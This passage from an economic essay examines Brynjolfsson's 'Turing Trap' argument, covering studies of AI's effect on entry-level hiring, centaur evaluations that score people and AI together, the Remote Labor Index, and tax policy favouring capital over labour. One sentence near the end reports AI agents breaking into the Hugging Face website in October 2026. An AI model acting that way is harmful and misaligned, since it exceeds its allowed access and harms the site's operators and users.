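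Unemployment records miss people who have never had a job, and these people matter most if employers are hiring fewer beginners. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that gap also began to open before ChatGPT's release. But the profiles record new jobs only until the end of 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that the gap they had found persists when they control for interest rates, and that it kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position, so the later decline was more than a correction of an earlier boom.

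Gaines (2026) reported in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* that David Deming, an economist at Harvard, blames remote work, because beginners are harder to train when they are at home. In the same article, Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago argued that if AI were replacing workers, firms that use a lot of it should be hiring fewer people. He cited a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which the biggest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adopting it. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, however, found that AI-adopting firms cut early-career hiring by 22%. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a firm that buys a lot of AI may have been growing or reorganising anyway.

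Studies elsewhere are also mixed. Rost and Stephany cite German research in which the link between AI and young people's employment was negative but too weak to distinguish from chance. In their own experiment, they asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more staff. When the work required judgement, managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of a beginner. They also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced people, though by less than their hiring of beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase demand for experience. The managers were only describing what they expected to do, but their answers are a reason not to assume that AI will complement older workers.

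Young people in occupations exposed to AI have clearly fallen behind, and AI is a plausible part of the reason. It is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the decline started early. Brynjolfsson said much the same to Gaines in August 2026, calling AI "part of the story".

### What experience is worth

Brynjolfsson's explanation for the gap draws on the essay. Language models learn from what people have written down, and graduates arrive at work knowing mostly what was in their textbooks. Experienced workers also know things they have learned from practice and colleagues, which a company cannot easily copy. The 2026 revision of *Canaries* gives this some support. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on written knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on unwritten knowledge.

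Experience protects people only if they can get it. Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, caused an argument among economists in October 2026 by saying that he would choose current AI over 20 of its staff. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 people did in his time. Some of them were recent graduates learning the profession by doing that work. If employers stop hiring such graduates, fewer workers will later have the knowledge that gives them bargaining power.

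The model Brynjolfsson published with Hitzig in 2025 strengthens the theoretical case for his argument about power by showing when owners have a reason to centralise control. But it provides no evidence of how often that happens, nor can the employment data, which record who has a job and not who makes the decisions.

Brynjolfsson has not shortened his forecast much. In *AI, jobs, and productivity*, a Faster, Please! podcast interview, he said he expected "several decades" in which people and machines would work together, and he thought most of his friends in Silicon Valley were too impatient. But he also wanted people to start preparing for a time when AI can do almost everything. He worried less about whether there would be enough wealth then than about whether people would still have freedom and a say in decisions. In July 2026 he, Deming and Humlum signed an open letter warning that AI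 could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and might displace many workers.

The first part of the forecast, that people would still be indispensable in 2030, looks fairly safe. American unemployment was 4.1% in June 2026, and 5.7% among recent graduates. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The economy would still depend on people, but nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed and so unable to bargain by withholding their labour.

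## What became of his proposals on benchmarks and taxes

In "The Turing Trap", Brynjolfsson asked AI researchers for new benchmarks and governments for a tax code that does not favour machines over workers. He developed the benchmark proposal himself, though slowly. Congress has mostly moved tax policy in the opposite direction, even as economists and officials have begun to talk about AI in terms much like his.

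### Scoring people and AI together

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Brynjolfsson wanted benchmarks for systems that "exceed anything that could be done by humans alone", and in November 2022 he told Korinek that he hoped to publish some within about a year. But a machine can meet that description without augmenting anyone, as a pocket calculator already does.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) addressed this problem in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They proposed "centaur evaluations," which score a person and an AI working together instead of the AI alone. Chess players had already called teams of people and computers centaurs, after the half-human creature.

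The designers of such a test have to choose the participants and decide how much training to give them. They also need an interface through which person and machine work together, and a scoring rule. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project, borrows a formula from economics to compare the results. If *K* is the computing budget, *L* the minutes of human time and *Y* the team's performance, then for model *i*

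*Y* = *f*<sub>i</sub>(*K*, *L*).

Economists use the same kind of function to relate a factory's output to its capital and labour. Testers measure the person alone, *f*<sub>i</sub>(0, *L*), the AI alone, *f*<sub>i</sub>(*K*, 0), and the two together. They can also vary the time allowed to measure how much an extra minute of human work adds, ∂*f*<sub>i</sub>/∂*L*. This last number is relevant to the essay's warning because an employer has little reason to pay for a person's time if more of it adds nothing.

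Much depends on which number people treat as the score. The following are invented results for two models on a 100-point task.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 40 |
| AI alone | 60 | 80 |
| Person and AI together | 75 | 81 |
| Gain from adding the AI | 35 | 41 |
| Gain from adding the person | 15 | 1 |

Model B scores higher than model A both alone and in a team, although its human partner contributes almost nothing. Only the last row favours model A, and a developer could raise that number by making a model worse at working alone. A leaderboard for teams would therefore not be enough to steer researchers towards augmentation. The lab recommends reporting the separate results as well as the team's, which would at least show the difference.

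Testing people and AI together can also reveal effects that ordinary benchmarks miss. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) cite research in which making an AI more accurate could make the team perform worse, because people found the more complex model harder to predict. They also cite a study in which non-experts wrote better when a language model commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when it wrote the main text for them.

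Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of checking whether social science findings can be reproduced. People helped by AI did better than AI-led teams but did not outperform people working without it.

Experiments like these are slow and expensive. Researchers need ethical approval and must recruit participants, who differ in skill and motivation. Participants also differ in how well they use AI, so a model's score may depend on who worked with it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing platforms, hiring crowd workers and using AI to simulate human partners. They concede that simulated people probably show too little of the fatigue, bias and emotion of real ones, so they would use simulations for early trials and save real participants mainly for systems close to release.

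For a first benchmark, Kulveit and colleagues propose giving programmers real software problems under four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two working separately on the same job. The programmers would also solve problems without help before and after the session, to show whether they had learned anything. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's main concern was keeping human labour economically relevant. Kulveit and colleagues go a little further and also want AI that asks good questions and teaches its users.

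*UpBench* (2025), a benchmark based on real work from the labour market, cites Brynjolfsson's proposal on benchmarks as a reason to study how people and AI agents interact. But in November 2026, three years after he had hoped to have his measures ready, the Stanford lab was still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

Meanwhile, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was drawing attention with a test of AI working alone. It gave AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, that paid professionals had already completed. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good. The test resembles a Turing test for paid work, except that the AI has to match the quality of a person's work rather than pass for a person.

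The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, helped by better software around the model. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for a newer model in its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. At that pace, researchers running a six-month study with human participants may be measuring a model that most people have stopped using by the time they finish.

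Workers and governments need to know how much paid work AI can do alone, so the index is useful even to someone who shares Brynjolfsson's worries. Kulveit and colleagues also want to keep such tests. But Anthropic published its 41.3% score in the post that introduced the model, and a company that advertises a score has a reason to raise it. There is no equally well-known score that a company can raise by making freelancers better at their work.

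### Two companies with a billion dollars each

Brynjolfsson's main request to governments was to stop taxing work more heavily than capital. He imagined two companies that each use AI to make a profit of $1 billion, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but the first company and its staff also pay payroll and income taxes. The second company therefore "pays far less in total taxes".

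The comparison is misleading because the first company creates more value. It makes $1 billion after paying its staff, so its output is worth $1 billion plus the cost of employing them. The comparison would isolate the effect of the tax rates only if both companies had the same value added, which is sales minus purchases from other firms.

The last column of the table includes that correction, assuming for illustration that every worker is single, has no children and earns $100,000. The employer's payroll tax adds $7,650 per worker. The rates are federal rates for 2026, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

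| | 1,000 workers | No workers, equal profit | No workers, equal value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 1,107.7 | 1,000 | 1,107.7 |
| Cost of employing people | 107.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit before tax | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,107.7 |
| Corporate tax (21%) | 210 | 210 | 232.6 |
| Payroll and income tax on wages | 28.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total tax | 238.5 | 210 | 232.6 |

In Brynjolfsson's example, the company with workers generates $28.5 million more in tax than the other company when their profits are equal, but only $5.9 million more when their value added is equal. About four-fifths of the difference therefore arises because the company with workers produces more.

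The remaining gap can even reverse if the company without workers pays its extra profit to shareholders in the top tax bracket, who then owe 23.8% of it, or another $20.2 million. But if the company keeps the money and its shares rise in value, shareholders owe nothing until they sell. If they die first, their heirs can escape tax on the gain altogether, as Brynjolfsson pointed out.

These totals are a poor guide to what a manager will do, because a manager deciding whether to automate a job compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine. Each worker in the example costs the company $107,650 and takes home $79,180. A machine costing $90,000 a year is therefore $17,650 cheaper than the worker. Without taxes, the company could pay the worker $79,180 and leave them just as well off, so the machine would cost more than the worker. This is a better argument for Brynjolfsson's conclusion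 than his own example, although it somewhat exaggerates the machine's tax advantage, because the machine's price includes taxes on the wages and profits of the people who made it.

In an endnote, he cited a 2020 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* They estimated that the tax rate on labour was between a quarter and a third, compared with about 10% on equipment and software in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. In their model, the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4% and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. The gap in rates is large enough to matter, but no country has tested the predicted effect on employment by adopting such a mix.

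One reason for the low rate on equipment is that the 2017 law let companies deduct its full price at once. A company that buys a $100,000 machine saves $21,000 in corporate tax straight away. The government later takes 21% of what the machine earns, but it has also covered 21% of the cost, so the corporate tax does little to discourage the purchase. The full deduction was temporary and began to shrink in 2023. In July 2025, Congress restored it permanently, which made machines more attractive to companies choosing between a machine and a worker. The same law lets some workers deduct tips and overtime pay until 2028, but it does not lower the payroll tax that their employers owe.

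Economists have long had a reason for taxing capital lightly, which is that a tax on the return from saving compounds over time. Money that grows at 5% a year is worth seven times as much after 40 years, but only 4.8 times as much if a 20% tax cuts the return to 4%. The tax reduces the final sum by almost a third, compared with 9% after ten years. People may respond by saving less, which leaves companies with less equipment and workers with lower wages. Brynjolfsson acknowledged in another endnote that favouring wage income would reverse this "classic result", but he thought the social benefits of widely shared prosperity could justify it.

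Brynjolfsson distinguishes between automation and augmentation, but a higher tax on equipment would fall on the carpenter's drill as well as on the machine that replaces a cashier. His other suggestion, a larger tax credit for people on low wages, avoids this problem because it makes work pay more without making tools more expensive. However, the government would have to find the money elsewhere.

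### Similar ideas in politics

Acemoglu and two colleagues at MIT, David Autor and Simon Johnson, have produced the most developed programme along these lines. In February 2026 they published a paper calling for AI that makes human skill and expertise more valuable, according to MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*. They divided technologies into five types and found that only one, the type that creates new tasks for people, was unambiguously good for workers. Their example was modern cabling and lighting, which gave electricians more complicated systems to install and maintain.

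The Hamilton Project, the Brookings Institution programme that published the paper, lists among its proposals government grants for pro-worker AI, a more even tax code, and markets that give workers some ownership of their expertise and data. Acemoglu went further in a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He argued that making AI imitate human intelligence was a mistake, and called for equal tax rates on labour and capital and a tax on digital advertising.

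Much of this could have come from "The Turing Trap", but Brynjolfsson did not necessarily inspire it. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans describes the idea that people choose the direction of technology as the cornerstone of 30 years of Acemoglu's work. Brynjolfsson's essay cites several of Acemoglu's publications, including a 2002 article on the subject.

Byron Auguste, a former White House economic adviser, and Heck (2026) credit Brynjolfsson by name in *The Turing Trap is turning into a Talent Trap* and warn employers against treating workers' skills as fixed. About 75 "gateway" occupations, such as customer service, account for 62% of the job changes that lead to higher pay, and roughly half of those routes are highly exposed to AI. Automating the gateway jobs would therefore also hurt people who have not reached them yet.

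Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, his co-author on the study of occupations and machine learning, chaired the committee that wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, which the US National Academies released in late 2024. The committee advised policy-makers but had no power to change taxes or budgets.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 promised that AI would complement Americans' work and not replace it. The language is similar to Brynjolfsson's, but the plan does not credit him, and it came less than three weeks after the tax law that restored the full deduction for equipment. The plan did ask the Treasury to clarify that employers could pay for training in AI skills tax-free. That is a small step towards another of the essay's proposals, public support for training. Companies neglect training because a newly trained worker may leave for a competitor.

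In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. Its aim is the same as Brynjolfsson's, but officials would have to decide which machines replace people, a decision he wanted them to avoid. Congress has not adopted the tax.

### Whether governments can steer AI

Joshua Gans, who co-wrote "The Turing Transformation", thinks the whole programme rests on a confusion. In *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, he points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that gives more people an expert's abilities can lower the value of those abilities. Schools do the same, since reading no longer earned a premium once everyone could read, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers.

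Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which technologies will help. An AI tool for teachers might lead schools to hire more of them, or it might let people with less training do the job. He wants economists to first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. AEI's *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* takes up the same point and recommends education, competition and stronger safety nets instead.

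Brynjolfsson's essay partly answers Gans by identifying a harm that market prices don't reflect, the damage that job losses do to a town. He also wanted broad incentives, which he compared to a carbon tax, so that officials would not have to judge each invention. But a carbon tax works because inspectors can measure tonnes of carbon, and nobody has a unit for automation. Taxing labour and capital more equally needs no such unit, so it is the easiest of his proposals to defend against Gans. However, it is imprecise and would leave most decisions about AI unchanged.

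*AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, adds that even inventors rarely foresee what their inventions will be used for. A few years after building the first laser, Theodore Maiman called it "a solution seeking a problem". The essay also warns that large AI companies would use their expertise to shape the rules in their own favour. It favours helping the people who lose out instead, and cites the mechanical switches that replaced American telephone operators. Many operators never found equally good work, but later generations of young women found other jobs, and the switches led to modern telecommunications.

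That history supports helping displaced workers instead of blocking a machine. But the operators bore the loss themselves, which shows why Brynjolfsson was reluctant to rely on help alone.

Acemoglu and Gans argued about control over AI again in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into the website Hugging Face. Acemoglu wanted to confine AI to safe uses. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replied that this would stop experiments and leave discovery to a few people. He preferred to deal with the harm as it appeared, much as societies manage people "with all their distortions". His reply weakens Brynjolfsson's proposals less than Acemoglu's, because the exchange was more about security than jobs and a ban on certain uses is a far stronger measure than a change in tax rates.

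Acemoglu also argued that democratic institutions, not experts, should direct a technology this important. This is a reason to let the public steer AI, but voters are no better than officials at predicting which inventions will replace workers.
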